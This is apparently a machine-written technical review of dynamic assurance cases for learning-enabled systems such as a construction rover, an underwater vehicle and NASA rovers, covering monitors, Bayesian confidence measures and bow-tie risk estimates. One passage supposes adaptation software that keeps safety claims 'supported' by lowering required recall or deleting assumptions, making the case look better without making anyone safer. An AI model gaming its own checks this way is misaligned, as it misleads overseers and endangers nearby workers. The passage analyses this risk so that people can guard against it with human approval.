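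The gain in the table is the second controller's average distance from the target divided by the first controller's. A gain of 2 means that the first controller, the one with current values, was on average half as far from the target.

| Scenario | What the second controller assumed | Gain in reliability | Gain in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra patients flood the hub with messages | The hub is as reliable as the engineer estimated | 2.66 | 3.36 |
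| Sensor settings have to suit the patient | Settings that do not suit this patient | 3.04 | 9.30 |
| Sensors switch off to recharge | All sensors are available | 1.98 | 4.09 |

The cost formula had 60 parameters, took up 22 kilobytes, and needed at most 0.02 seconds to evaluate. A rover could easily evaluate a formula of that size several times a second.

The gains are less informative, because a controller with correct information should do better than one with false information. The experiment does not show whether the formulas beat a simpler method that also has current values. The measure also counts a reliability of 95 percent as an error because it is 5 points above the target. That makes sense for saving battery power, but detecting more people than required is not a problem.

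About 180 seconds into the third scenario, three sensors dropped out at once and the controller could not find any settings that met the target. It recovered a few seconds later, when one sensor had recharged. A moving rover cannot wait that long, so its engineers would need a fallback, such as halting, for when the search fails. Solano and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the adaptation policies by hand and tested only one system, and that rare catastrophic events need further work.

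The rover would also have trouble supplying the reliability values because it can't observe which people its detector missed, whereas the sensor network can observe whether a reading arrived at the hub. The rover's engineers could calculate the detector's recall for each oracle category from the recordings they use to check the oracle on site. The formula would then estimate reliability in the current dust, though any oracle errors would affect the estimate.

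### What the rover demonstration leaves unmeasured

The MoDALAS scenarios show that an image of dust or flare can lead, through the goal model, to a specific change in the rover's speed, which the rover can later undo. Covid-19 restrictions prevented a full-scale experiment on the construction site, so the evidence comes from a laboratory prototype and simulated dust, rain and flare.

Langford and colleagues do not report how often the whole system fails to respond to dust, how often it slows down or halts for no reason, or how long it takes to respond. They also do not compare a rover that uses MoDALAS with one that always drives slowly, which would need no oracle. The accuracy figures in Langford's dissertation cover only the oracle.

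Delays in adapting matter a great deal at close range. Cheng and colleagues define settling time as the time between the system detecting the need to adapt and reaching the desired state. Suppose thin dust reaches the rover while it is turning at 2 metres per second. The oracle takes 0.2 seconds to recognize the dust, and the loop takes another 0.1 seconds to choose a tactic. MoDALAS is designed to wait for a safe moment before it changes settings, so the rover first finishes its turn, which takes a second. It then takes half a second to slow to 1 metre per second. The settling time is 1.6 seconds, which excludes the oracle's 0.2 seconds. Between the dust arriving and the rover reaching its cautious speed, the rover travels about 3.35 metres. If the detector finds people in this dust only within 1.5 metres, the rover may reach someone before it has finished adapting.

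The engineers may have to let the rover brake gently during a turn or limit its speed in turns whenever trucks are nearby. Cheng and colleagues state that requirements must hold during an adaptation as well as before and after it. The goal model should therefore include the time the rover takes to change its settings.

Langford, Zilberman and Cheng continued this line of work with Anunnaki, a framework that divides the monitoring and management of learned components into loosely connected services. This should make it easier to replace a part such as the oracle without rebuilding the rest. Each replacement would still need its own measurements, since a more accurate oracle that takes a second longer could make the rover less safe.

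Most of these measurements would not be difficult to collect. In the prototype, the steps of the loop exchange their results as messages, so a timestamped log would show the delay from the oracle's prediction to the change in speed. To measure the delay before the prediction, someone would have to mark in the video when the dust first covered a mannequin on the haul road. Runs in clear air would provide the false alarms, and runs behind a passing truck would provide the missed alarms.

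## How does run-time evidence change the assurance case?

Data collected during operation, such as a rover's log from driving through dust, may strengthen, weaken or contradict the safety argument its engineers wrote earlier. In a dynamic assurance case, people or software use this data to re-evaluate the argument's claims. They need more categories than "true" and "false", because a claim can lose its evidence without becoming false.

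### Supported, refuted and unsupported claims

During operation, a claim can be in one of three states:

- Supported: Its evidence applies to the present conditions, and no observation contradicts it.
- Refuted: Observations show that it is false.
- Unsupported: No observation contradicts it, but its evidence does not apply to the present conditions, or nobody can tell whether it does.

Suppose the rover's assurance case includes the claim that the detector reports at least 95 percent of people within braking range, and the only evidence for it is a test report on images taken in clear air.

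| What happens | Requirement on the detector | Claim about the detector |
|---|---|---|
| The rover drives in clear air | Met | Supported |
| Thin dust reaches the rover while nobody is near | Not violated | Unsupported |
| A worker comes within braking range, and the detector reports her | Not violated | Unsupported |
| Recordings of 40 encounters in thin dust show that the detector missed 10 people | Violated | Refuted for thin dust |
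| The dust clears | Met | Supported for clear air |

In the second row nothing has gone wrong, yet the engineers no longer have grounds for their claim. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that builds on discussions at a seminar on such systems, also points out that confidence in the assumptions behind a system's safety argument may fall before the system violates any safety condition. A monitor that checks only for violations would not react before the fourth row.

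The single success in the third row is too little evidence to support a detection rate of 95 percent, and a single miss would not refute it, since the claim allows one miss in twenty. Ten or more misses in 40 encounters would be strong evidence against the claim. If the detector found 95 percent of people and the encounters were independent, it would miss that many less than once in 10,000 such samples.

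Unsupported and refuted claims call for different responses. If the claim is unsupported, the rover should drive more cautiously and the engineers should collect evidence in dust, though the detector may work fine there. If the claim is refuted, the engineers have to withdraw it and either retrain the detector or keep the rover out of dust. An unsupported claim is supported again as soon as the air clears, but the claim about dust remains refuted.

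Refuting a subclaim also does not refute the claim above it. The detector may miss a quarter of the people in thin dust and the rover may still hit nobody, perhaps because it halts. The higher claim loses its support unless another branch of the argument is sufficient. Software that passes these states up a GSN tree should therefore mark the parent "unsupported". By contrast, in a goal model such as the one in MoDALAS, one failed subgoal gives an AND parent the value 0.

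In MoDALAS, claim C3, which rests on the evaluated goal model, loses support when dust arrives and regains it when the rover has slowed down. Langford and colleagues leave managing a changing assurance case to future work.

Zheng and colleagues propose making a system's freedom to act depend on the state of its assurance argument. They use the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable learned controller with a simple safe controller that engineers can verify. A monitor checks whether the assumptions behind the learned controller still hold. As uncertainty grows, the system first tightens its operating limits, then blocks individual actions, and finally hands control to the safe controller. The rover's cautious mode and halt fit this scheme.

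### AC-ROS: adapting a robot to keep its claims supported

*AC-ROS* (Cheng, Clark and colleagues, 2020) evaluates the assurance case itself, whereas MoDALAS evaluates the goal model. The Robot Operating System (ROS) is widely used software that connects the parts of a robot, but it does not assure that a robot still meets its requirements after adapting. With AC-ROS, engineers draw the argument in GSN and attach utility functions to it. A MAPE-K loop, set up from the GSN model, evaluates these functions while the robot drives and adapts the robot to keep the claims supported. The test vehicle was EvoRally, a one-fifth-scale autonomous car.

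One claim about the construction rover is that it can stop before reaching anyone it detects. A function for this claim could compare the stopping distance with the distance to the nearest reported person, and return 0 if loose gravel made the stopping distance too long. The loop would then lower the speed, and an engineer who opened the case could see which claim had failed. With MoDALAS, the engineer would see only that C3 had failed.

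However, this function checks whether the rover is behaving as the claim requires, not whether the evidence still applies. If thin dust arrives when nobody is near, the function would return 1. To detect that the evidence no longer applies, the engineers also have to attach a function to the assumption that the air is clear, for example one that returns 1 only while the oracle's category is "little impact". Some assumptions can't be checked this way, such as the assumption that the April images were labeled correctly, because no rover reading can be used to detect a labeling mistake.

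### ENTRUST: completing an argument after each adaptation

Some claims have no evidence before deployment because they depend on values not yet known. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, leave marked placeholders for the missing evidence in the GSN argument. Their method, ENTRUST, fills the placeholders while the system runs.

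The main example is an underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure the same property of the water, such as its salinity. It can switch each sensor on or off and change its speed. It has four requirements:

- R1: Take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 metres.
- R2: Use at most 120 joules on the sensors per 10 metres.
- R3: Among the configurations that satisfy R1 and R2, use the one with the lowest cost, w₁E + w₂/v, where E is the sensors' energy use over 10 metres, v is the speed, and the weights w₁ and w₂ state how much saving energy and saving time matter.
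- R4: Stop if the controller finds no such configuration within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate.

R4 holds whatever the sensors do, so the engineers verified it before deployment with UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with timing. They also verified nine general properties of the control loop, including that it cannot get stuck and that it carries out every plan it makes. Each check took at most 12 minutes. The evidence for R1 to R3 depends on the sensors' current rates, so the placeholders for that evidence stayed empty.

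In one scenario, the vehicle travels at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on, and sensor 3 slows from four measurements per second to one. If the vehicle kept this configuration, it would collect only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres. The controller updates its model with the new rate and uses PRISM to evaluate the seven combinations of sensors at 21 speeds each, or 147 configurations in all. It discards those that violate R1 or R2 and selects the remaining one with the lowest cost, which uses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. ENTRUST then adds PRISM's results to the argument as solutions for R1 to R3, which completes the case for that configuration. It also stores the earlier versions so that an auditor can see what justified each configuration when it was used.

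The run-time check for the underwater vehicle took less than 1.5 seconds. In a second case study, a currency trading system chose between two providers for each of six services, and checking all 64 configurations took less than 2 seconds. If the system found no suitable configuration in time, it placed no orders. Calinescu and colleagues also tested the underwater vehicle with three to six sensors, randomly varying its energy use and cost weights 30 times for each number of sensors. The controller found a valid configuration whenever one existed and otherwise stopped the vehicle. Checking time grows exponentially with the number of sensors or providers, so this version of ENTRUST suits systems with up to a few hundred configurations.

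The vehicle and all the failures were simulated. ENTRUST also assumes that the system under control and its requirements are correct, and leaves the argument for both to other methods. On the rover, the detector would be part of that system. ENTRUST could show that the controller chose a suitable speed for a given recall, but the claim about the detector's recall would need a separate argument.

The same PRISM result selects the configuration and then serves as evidence for it. If the engineers overestimated the sensors' accuracy at 3.2 metres per second, the controller would choose the wrong speed, and the assurance case would contain a calculation supporting that choice. Engineers can only find such an error with data that the controller did not use, such as water samples.

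R1 is unsupported from the moment sensor 3 slows until the new configuration is in place. At the highest speed in the example, the vehicle travels 10 metres in 2 seconds, which is a tolerable gap in a salinity survey. At 2 metres per second, the rover would travel 4 metres in the same time, which is twice its stopping distance, so it should slow down as soon as dust arrives and complete the argument afterwards.

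### AdvoCATE: flight software and a person in between

*Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues) connects an assurance case to Troupe, a NASA project to build a fleet of rovers that map their surroundings together. The case is in AdvoCATE, a tool that stores the hazard log, the GSN argument and "bow-tie" diagrams. A bow-tie diagram has a hazard in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with risk-reducing controls in between.

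One hazard is that a rover hits an obstacle or gets stuck because its position estimate is wrong. A Kalman filter corrects for noise in the position sensor by combining successive readings into a better estimate, but a very large error can still distort that estimate. To catch such errors, one further control rejects readings outside fixed limits, and another rejects changes that are impossible given the rover's speed and heading. The engineers initially estimated that both controls would catch 99 percent of the large errors, and the remaining risk in the diagram depends on that estimate.

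The method turns the estimate into something that people can watch during operation:

1. Engineers choose measures that affect the risk, such as how often the rover detects a position error.
2. They write the matching requirements in FRET, a NASA tool that translates a restricted form of English into temporal logic. One requirement is that whenever the position quality is critical, it must recover to "low" within one second.
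3. Two other tools, Copilot and R2U2, supply monitors that run alongside the rover's flight software without changes to its other programs.
4. The ground control software displays the results.

One test used a single rover, which sat on a table for a minute. Somebody then moved it around, took it off the table and put it back several times. The number of violations rose when the position and speed estimates became unreasonable. Position quality sometimes fell below the optimal level of 70 percent, but the critical-quality requirement failed only during start-up.

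The test shows that the measures reach the ground, but it can't confirm the 99 percent figure because the monitor counts only the errors it catches. A log with 40 caught errors would look the same whether the controls had missed none or ten. To detect missed errors, Troupe's engineers would need a second source for the rover's position, such as a camera above the table. Even if the controls caught every large error, the engineers would need to observe 299 of them to support a rate above 99 percent with 95 percent confidence.

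Sljivo and colleagues leave it to future work to feed the measures directly into the assurance case. For now, someone has to read the measures from the screen and revise the risk estimate in AdvoCATE. This is slower than ENTRUST, but a person sees every change before it enters the argument.

### Who may change the argument?

A reviewer who approved the underwater vehicle's case approved its reasoning, including the step from PRISM's result to R1. ENTRUST fills in new results without changing that reasoning. If the software instead added a new line of argument or dropped a claim, nobody would have judged whether the resulting claims were enough.

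The danger is greatest when software has the task of keeping claims supported. If the rover's claim about detection loses its support in dust, slowing down is one way to repair the case. Reducing the required recall from 95 to 90 percent is another, and so is deleting the assumption about clear air. The last two would make the case look better without making anyone safer. Engineers could prevent this by deciding in advance which changes the software may make:

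| Change | Example on the rover | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| New result for an existing claim | This week's count of missed people replaces last week's | Software, by a rule that a reviewer has approved |
| Switch to another approved branch | The claim for thin dust replaces the claim for clear air | Software |
| New limit or tolerance | The required recall falls from 95 to 90 percent | A reviewer |
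| New reasoning | The case starts to rely on lidar in dust | A reviewer, before the rover relies on it |

The first row also needs care, because software that is allowed to choose which recordings to count can change the result as effectively as if it moved the limit.

Researchers at the University of Tulsa have worked on MAPE-SAC, a framework for adapting the argument. It runs beside an ordinary MAPE-K loop and manages security assurance cases. A failed sensor, a change in road conditions or a cyberattack can trigger an adaptation. A loop that adapts the argument needs limits like those in the table more than ENTRUST does.

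A proof assistant could do some of the reviewing. Gleirscher, Foster and Nemouchi describe two argument patterns, one for constructing an assurance case and one for extending it when operational needs change. They write both in Isabelle and use a mobile ground robot as the example. Isabelle can check that the formal steps of an extension follow from its premises, but a person still has to judge whether the premises are true of the robot.

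Calinescu and colleagues suggest that human operators could use the completed case to endorse major reconfigurations. This works only if the system can wait for a response. Their underwater vehicle usually cannot reach its operator during a mission, and a rover in dust can wait less than a second. Both need a safe state they can enter without asking, needing human approval only to leave it in a new way. For example, the rover could halt by itself but ask the site supervisor before it resumes on a route through a kind of dust that the case does not cover.

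The supervisor needs enough information to refuse an update to the assurance argument. Zheng and colleagues list what an operator should learn after an intervention: why it happened, which assumption failed, what became more uncertain, and whether the safe controller has taken over. If the message were only "argument updated, approve?", the supervisor would probably approve every time.

### Confidence in the latest version

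If the assurance case changes every day, reviewers must repeatedly decide whether they believe it. Diemert (2026), in the University of Victoria doctoral thesis *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, points out that little is known about whether practitioners use the available methods for assessing confidence. Diemert interviewed practitioners and drew up requirements for a better method. It should be easy to understand, produce results that are easy to interpret, depend less on one person's opinion, allow nuanced reasoning, and take a reasonable amount of effort. These requirements suggest that a more precise formula alone would not persuade practitioners to adopt a method.

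According to the thesis, existing numerical methods also can't account for the dynamic parts of a changing case, such as live performance data, and have no way to represent defeaters. In Diemert's own method, Certus, people express belief in phrases such as "very high belief" and can make that belief depend on whether a piece of evidence is available or on the value of an indicator. The rover's engineers might write that belief in the detection claim is very high while the weekly review finds fewer than 2 percent of people missed, and low otherwise.

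People therefore decide before deployment how new data will change their belief. Under the method, they also set criteria for deployment and continued operation, monitor their belief against those criteria, and choose a response when belief falls too low. An engineer who wrote the 2 percent limit in April will find it harder to dismiss 4 percent in July. Diemert evaluated Certus with several analyses and one case study, which cannot show whether practitioners would keep using it.

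### Evidence that expires and evidence that transfers

Evidence can stop applying when the system or its environment changes. Discarding all of it after every update would be safe but very expensive. If all of it were kept, the assurance case would rely on tests of a detector that is no longer installed.

Zheng and colleagues propose to divide the case along contracts between components. A contract states what a component assumes, A, and what it guarantees if the assumption holds, G. By the usual rule for such contracts, a new component with contract (A′, G′) can replace the old one if

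A ⇒ A′ and G′ ⇒ G.

The new component must work wherever the old one had to and guarantee at least as much. The evidence about the other components then still holds, and the engineers only have to produce evidence about the new one.

Suppose the old detector guarantees 95 percent recall in clear air. The engineers retrain it on dusty images, and new tests show 96 percent recall in both clear air and thin dust. The new contract satisfies both conditions, so the braking tests remain valid. The April test report does not apply to the retrained detector, because it covers the old network weights.

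The rule can catch only the problems that the contract covers. If the retrained detector needs an extra 0.1 seconds per image, a rover moving at 2 metres per second travels another 0.2 metres before it brakes. This update could still satisfy a contract that mentions only recall. The contract also needs separate figures for different conditions, because retraining might raise average recall while making the detector worse at finding people who are crouching. Zheng and colleagues would include response times, sensor quality and environmental conditions in the contract.

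Engineers who retrain the detector can easily overlook the oracle. Enlil trained the oracle on how dust affected the old detector, so the categories it assigns may overstate or understate the effect on the new one. Its estimate of the dust itself should still be good. The engineers could apply the archived dust clouds to test images again, run the new detector on them and retrain the part of the oracle that assigns the category. They would then have to repeat the accuracy tests.

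| Evidence | After the detector is retrained | After new tires | When dry weather brings dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| April detector report | Expires | Applies | Applies only in clear air |
| Accuracy tests of the oracle | Expire | Apply | Apply if real dust resembles the simulated dust |
| Braking tests on damp ground | Apply | Expire | Expire if the ground is now loose |
| Proof that the planner keeps its distance from reported people | Applies | Applies if the proof's assumption about braking still holds | Applies, but does not cover unreported people |

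Changes in the surroundings are harder to notice than updates, which someone has to install. Zheng and colleagues describe a shift in the data that does not immediately make a system unsafe but invalidates the tests behind one of its run-time thresholds. If the rover met a new crew wearing gray jackets instead of orange vests, recall could fall even in clear air, and the oracle would keep predicting "little impact" because its predictions depend only on the dust. The typed links of ACCESS would not help either, because no file would have changed.

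It would therefore make sense to store each item of evidence with the conditions under which it applies, such as the detector version, the camera, the weather and the crew's clothing, and to add a review date in case something changes that nobody anticipated. Zheng and colleagues list rules for how evidence should change over a system's life as an open research problem. Until such rules exist, engineers have to choose the review date themselves, and for the rover's detector an interval of a month is easier to defend than a year.

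## Can the effect of uncertainty on a safety claim be given as a number?

When dust removes the support for the claim about the detector, the rover's engineers know that their case is weaker but not by how much. A site manager deciding whether the rover may run on a dusty afternoon would like a number. Engineers can calculate a useful number for events they can count, such as missed people or collisions. Researchers disagree about whether engineers can also calculate how much confidence a whole assurance case deserves.

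### Four quantities

If someone says that the rover is "90 percent safe", the number could mean at least four things.

| Quantity | What it states | Example on the rover |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of satisfaction | How close a measured value is to its target | The braking goal scores 0.80 |
| Probability of violation | How often the system fails a requirement in given conditions | The detector misses 10 percent of people in dust |
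| Confidence in a claim | How strongly the evidence supports a statement | The engineers are 90 percent sure that the detector misses fewer than 15 percent of people in dust |
| Risk | How likely harm is, combined with how severe it would be | One collision in 30 hours, at a speed that causes bruises |

The first is the fuzzy score from the relaxed goal model, which is not a probability. The other three can change independently. Suppose the detector misses 4 of 40 people in one test and 400 of 4,000 in another. Both tests give an estimate of 10 percent, but the larger test supports the claim of "fewer than 15 percent" much more strongly. A detector that really misses 15 percent of people would miss 10 percent or fewer in about a quarter of tests with 40 people, but almost never in a test with 4,000. If the engineers then put a foam bumper on the rover, the risk falls even though the detector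 misses as many people as before.

### The probability that a property holds now

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, estimate the probability that a system-level property holds and call the result an assurance measure. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centerline and how far its heading is off, and a conventional controller steers by those estimates. The aircraft should stay within 2 metres of the centerline, so the assurance measure is

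Pr(|CTE| < 2 m),

where CTE, the cross-track error, is the true distance from the centerline. The aircraft has only the network's estimate of this distance, much as the rover has only the detector's reports of where people are.

To calculate the measure, Asaadi and colleagues use a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that connects uncertain quantities through conditional probabilities and repeats the connections at each time step. The aircraft's true position depends on:

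- its position one step earlier;
- the estimates that the controller acted on at that step;
- the current camera image;
- whether a separate check has flagged the image as unlike the training data.

The model divides the runway into nine strips and gives each a probability. The measure is the total probability of the seven strips within 2 metres of the centerline. The model can also forecast about 2 seconds ahead without new images, in six steps of 0.33 seconds. Asaadi and colleagues based the forecast's length on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre line.

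They treat the claim as failed when the probability of being outside the line reaches 0.3. The table compares the model at this threshold with the neural network's own estimates in a flight simulator. All figures are percentages.

| Test conditions | Violations recognized: neural network | Violations recognized: Bayesian model | False alarms: neural network | False alarms: Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
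| Clear, 7:30 | 95 | 100 | 15 | 0 |
| Clear, 10:15 | 87 | 100 | 17 | 0 |
| Overcast, 7:30 | 85 | 100 | 13 | 0 |
| Clear, 11:45 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 2 |
| Overcast, 12:15 | 1 | 99 | 0 | 20 |

The last two rows are for a second version of the neural network, trained on different images. Under overcast skies, it detected almost none of the violations, while the Bayesian model detected nearly all of them but also raised many false alarms. Part of the improvement may come from 280 decision trees inside the Bayesian model, which provide a second reading of the same image.

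These results show that the model separates good situations from bad ones at one threshold. They don't show that the aircraft is within 2 metres in 95 of 100 cases where the measure is 0.95, though a reader would assume this from the number.

The threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Stopping at a probability of 0.3 makes sense if an uncorrected drift is about 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, because 0.3 × 2.3 is about equal to 0.7 × 1. That may be reasonable for an aircraft that is 2 metres off the centerline and still on the runway. If hitting a worker is 100,000 times as bad as an unnecessary halt, the rover should halt when the probability of hitting one reaches about 1 in 100,000. Asaadi and colleagues built their model from about 37,000 images, which is too few to estimate such a small probability reliably.

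### Bow-tie diagrams that change with the weather

The aircraft's measure stops at the 2-metre line, whereas a bow-tie diagram continues to the harm that might follow. For a car, the threat on the left of the diagram might be a pedestrian crossing the road. Prevention barriers may keep this threat from leading to the "top event" in the middle, the car approaching the pedestrian too fast. If that happens anyway, recovery barriers may still prevent the consequence on the right, a collision.

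In AdvoCATE, people revise the estimates in such a diagram by hand. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *ReSonAte*, recalculate them while the system runs. They call the current conditions the state, s, which includes the weather, any component failures and the outputs of run-time monitors. If R is the rate of an event and P(b | s) is the probability that barrier b works in state s, then

R(top event | s) = sum over all threats t of R(t | s) × product of (1 − P(b | s)) over the prevention barriers for t,

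R(consequence | s) = R(top event | s) × product of (1 − P(b | s)) over the recovery barriers.

The main test system is a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. Its learned controller is the prevention barrier, and a radar-based emergency brake is the recovery barrier. The brake works in about 83 percent of cases in the lightest rain and about 5 percent in the heaviest. It never works if the radar has failed.

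Hartsell and colleagues estimate these probabilities from simulations in which only one threat can occur. If the threat leads to the top event in k of n scenes with a given condition, then

P(b | condition) = 1 − (k + 1) / (n + 2).

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate away from 0 and 1 when there are few scenes. The method then combines the estimates for the separate conditions, assuming the conditions are independent given whether the barrier worked. This takes much less simulation than testing every combination of rain, blur and blocked cameras.

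In 608 simulated runs, the car averaged 0.829 collisions per minute. The changing estimate fit the number of collisions in each run much better than that average did, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 compared with −740.7, even though the average was calculated from the same runs. Hartsell and colleagues report the difference, 30.9, as a likelihood ratio, but the ratio is e^30.9, or about 26 trillion, so the result is far stronger than they state.

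The estimates were less accurate as absolute rates. They tended to be too high above one collision per minute, which is the safe direction, and too low below it. On the trend line for estimates up to 1.0, an estimate of 0.4 collisions per minute corresponds to about 0.5 observed. Any system that people would accept on a construction site has a far lower collision rate, and the experiment provides no information about rates that low. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that accidents in a refined system come from rare combinations of conditions, which random sampling of scenes seldom produces.

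The calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs lengthen each cycle from 0.024 to about 0.22 seconds. A rover moving at 2 metres per second would travel an extra 0.4 metres per cycle.

In an assurance case, ReSonAte can withdraw the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable when the estimate passes a limit. However, it updates only the likelihood. Each event has a fixed severity class, and Hartsell and colleagues leave changes in severity to future work.

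### A collision rate for the rover

The multiplication in a bow-tie diagram assumes that barriers fail independently once the state is known. Rain that weakens both the camera and the radar does not violate this assumption, because rain is part of the state. But a shared cause missing from the state can make the result much too low.

In dust, the rover meets 2 pedestrians an hour and its detector misses 12 percent of them. Each miss causes a collision unless slow mode prevents it, which it does in 95 percent of cases when it is active. A monitor switches on slow mode when it recognizes degraded conditions, and it recognizes a share r of the misses as occurring in such conditions. Then

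collisions per hour = 2 × 0.12 × (1 − 0.95r).

| Share of misses that the monitor recognizes | Collisions per hour | At full speed | In slow mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no monitor) | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.103 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| 1 (always in slow mode) | 0.012 | 0 | 0.012 |

An engineer might test the monitor on all kinds of dusty images, find that it recognizes 90 percent of them, and calculate a rate of 0.035 collisions an hour. But the monitor uses the same camera as the detector and may fail on the same images. If it recognizes only 60 percent of the cases in which the detector misses someone, the true rate is 0.103 collisions an hour, about three times as high. Over an eight-hour day, the chance of at least one collision rises from 24 to 56 percent.

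The risk grows more than the collision rate because the additional collisions happen at full speed. Full-speed collisions increase fourfold, from 0.024 to 0.096 an hour.

The formula also helps engineers decide what to improve. With r at 0.6, a perfect slow mode would reduce the rate only from 0.103 to 0.096, while raising r to 0.9 would reduce it to 0.035. If the engineers know from the site log that the afternoon will be dusty, they can leave slow mode on and get a lower rate than with either monitor. The monitor is useful because it lets the rover drive faster when the air is clear.

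To measure r, the engineers have to test the monitor on the detector's misses. At a miss rate of 12 percent, they need about 830 staged encounters in dust to collect 100 misses. If the monitor recognizes 60 of those, the plausible range for r is still about 0.5 to 0.7, and the collision rate could be from 0.08 to 0.13 an hour.

### Confidence in the assumptions behind a proof

Some systems have a mathematical proof that they are safe under stated assumptions. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, proposes using data gathered during operation to estimate the probability that those assumptions still hold. That probability is a lower bound on the probability of safety, because a system may stay safe after an assumption fails.

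The bound is more useful if it leaves out assumptions that don't matter at the moment. In the paper's example, an underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The assumption that the detector misses no obstacles matters only when it reports none, and the assumption that it reports no false obstacles matters only when it reports one. The paper explains this correctly, but its printed formula reverses the two assumptions. A monitor built from the formula would ignore missed obstacles whenever the detector reported a clear path. On the rover, it would ignore the possibility of a hidden worker whenever no one appeared in the image.

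The same group tested the idea in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021). Each assumption has a monitor that outputs a number M between 0 and 1. The first task is to calibrate M, so that the assumption holds in about 80 percent of the cases where M is 0.8. The expected calibration error is the average size of the remaining gap,

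ECE = average of |Pr(assumption holds | M) − M|.

If safety depends on two assumptions, one way to combine the outputs of their monitors is to multiply them, M₁ × M₂. Another is to take a weighted average, w₁M₁ + w₂M₂. A third is to use logistic regression, which needs data on both monitors at once.

The tests used two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. One was an underpowered car that had to climb a hill within 110 steps, though the hill was sometimes steeper than the proof assumed. The other was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, with a one-in-three chance that a fin would stick. The table shows how well each number predicted safety. "Separation" is the chance that a randomly chosen safe case gets a higher number than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

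| Number used | Car: ECE | Car: separation | Underwater vehicle: ECE | Underwater vehicle: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.70 | 0.111 | 0.80 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.67 | 0.239 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.78 | 0.107 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.74 | 0.188 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.76 | 0.079 | 0.83 |

The product did better than the weighted average on every measure here, as one would expect, because if one assumption has certainly failed, the product is zero but the average may still be 0.5.

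An average error of about 0.1 is acceptable for a warning light but too large for a decision that depends on the difference between 0.99 and 0.999. Errors in the unsafe direction matter most, so Ruchkin and colleagues also measure a monitor's maximum overconfidence. For the product, this was about 0.18 in both systems. When they recalibrated the monitors to penalize overconfidence, the product's overconfidence disappeared for the underwater vehicle but barely changed for the car, whose second monitor became more overconfident in its outputs of 0.9 and above. An operator would let a vehicle keep going on outputs that high. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such confidence as an early warning and leaving the final safety decision to something else.

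They also prove a limit on the error from end to end:

ECE for safety ≤ e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

The first term bounds the chance that safe behavior of the real system falls outside the model. The second bounds the chance that safe behavior of the model falls outside the assumptions, and the third is the calibration error of the combined monitor. A well-calibrated monitor would therefore still predict safety badly if the assumptions it monitored were irrelevant to safety. In the tests, 18 percent of the car's cases with a violated assumption were still safe, compared with 6 percent for the underwater vehicle.

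Ruchkin and colleagues caution that treating assumptions as independent may not be conservative if they share a cause of violation. When two assumptions must both hold, the error is small and usually conservative. If each holds with probability 0.9, independence gives a probability of 0.81 that both hold. The true probability is 0.9 if they are only ever violated together, for example by the same dust cloud, and 0.8 if they are never violated together. Barriers are different because one working barrier is enough. Ignoring a shared cause of barrier failure, such as a dust cloud that affects both the rover's camera and its lidar, makes the system look much safer than it is.

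### From a hazard analysis to an item of evidence

In the previous section, the April test report lost its force when the air became dusty. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, try to express that kind of loss as a number. Their system is automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself from a drop-off area to a parking space. The requirement is that it does not collide with pedestrians unless it is standing still. The method has five steps:

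1. Engineers list the car's abilities, such as detecting an obstacle, and the environmental conditions that each depends on.
2. They analyze a hazard, such as a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and draw a fault tree of the events that could cause it.
3. They turn the conditions behind those events into measurable attributes of the operational design domain (ODD). Heavy rain, for example, is 0.77 centimetres an hour or more, and the densest fog is visibility below 60 metres.
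4. They convert the fault tree into a Bayesian network. Experts fill in the first probabilities, which simulation data can later refine.
5. They connect the network to three solutions in the GSN argument, concerning the training data, the robustness of the neural network and the adequacy of the tests.

While the car drives, software enters the observed conditions e into the network and calculates

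P(q | e) = P(q, e) / P(e),

where q could be "the training data are suitable". On the rover, dust density would be one of the attributes. As the dust got thicker, confidence in the April test report would fall, and an engineer could follow the change from the hazard to the item of evidence. Of the four methods, this one comes closest to joining the hazard analysis to the assurance case.

It also has the weakest evidence. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance show that the software produces a confidence value in a CARLA simulation, but they do not compare the value with how often the car detected the pedestrian.

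One of the inputs can mislead as well. They measure how complete the training data are by the share of samples that show relevant scenarios,

m = relevant samples / all samples.

A set of 1,000 images with 500 pictures of one dust cloud would score 0.5, the same as a set with pictures of 500 different clouds, even though the second set is much better for training a detector.

The ODD limits can also be wrong. The method can refine them with rules that a program learns from simulation traces. In the published rules, one combination of speed, lighting and heavy rain is inside the ODD only when the fog value is at most 2,615. If this value is visibility in metres, as in the paper's list of attributes, the rule lets the car drive in lower visibility but not in higher. Someone who knows the system has to check such rules before they affect a confidence score.

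### The case against confidence numbers

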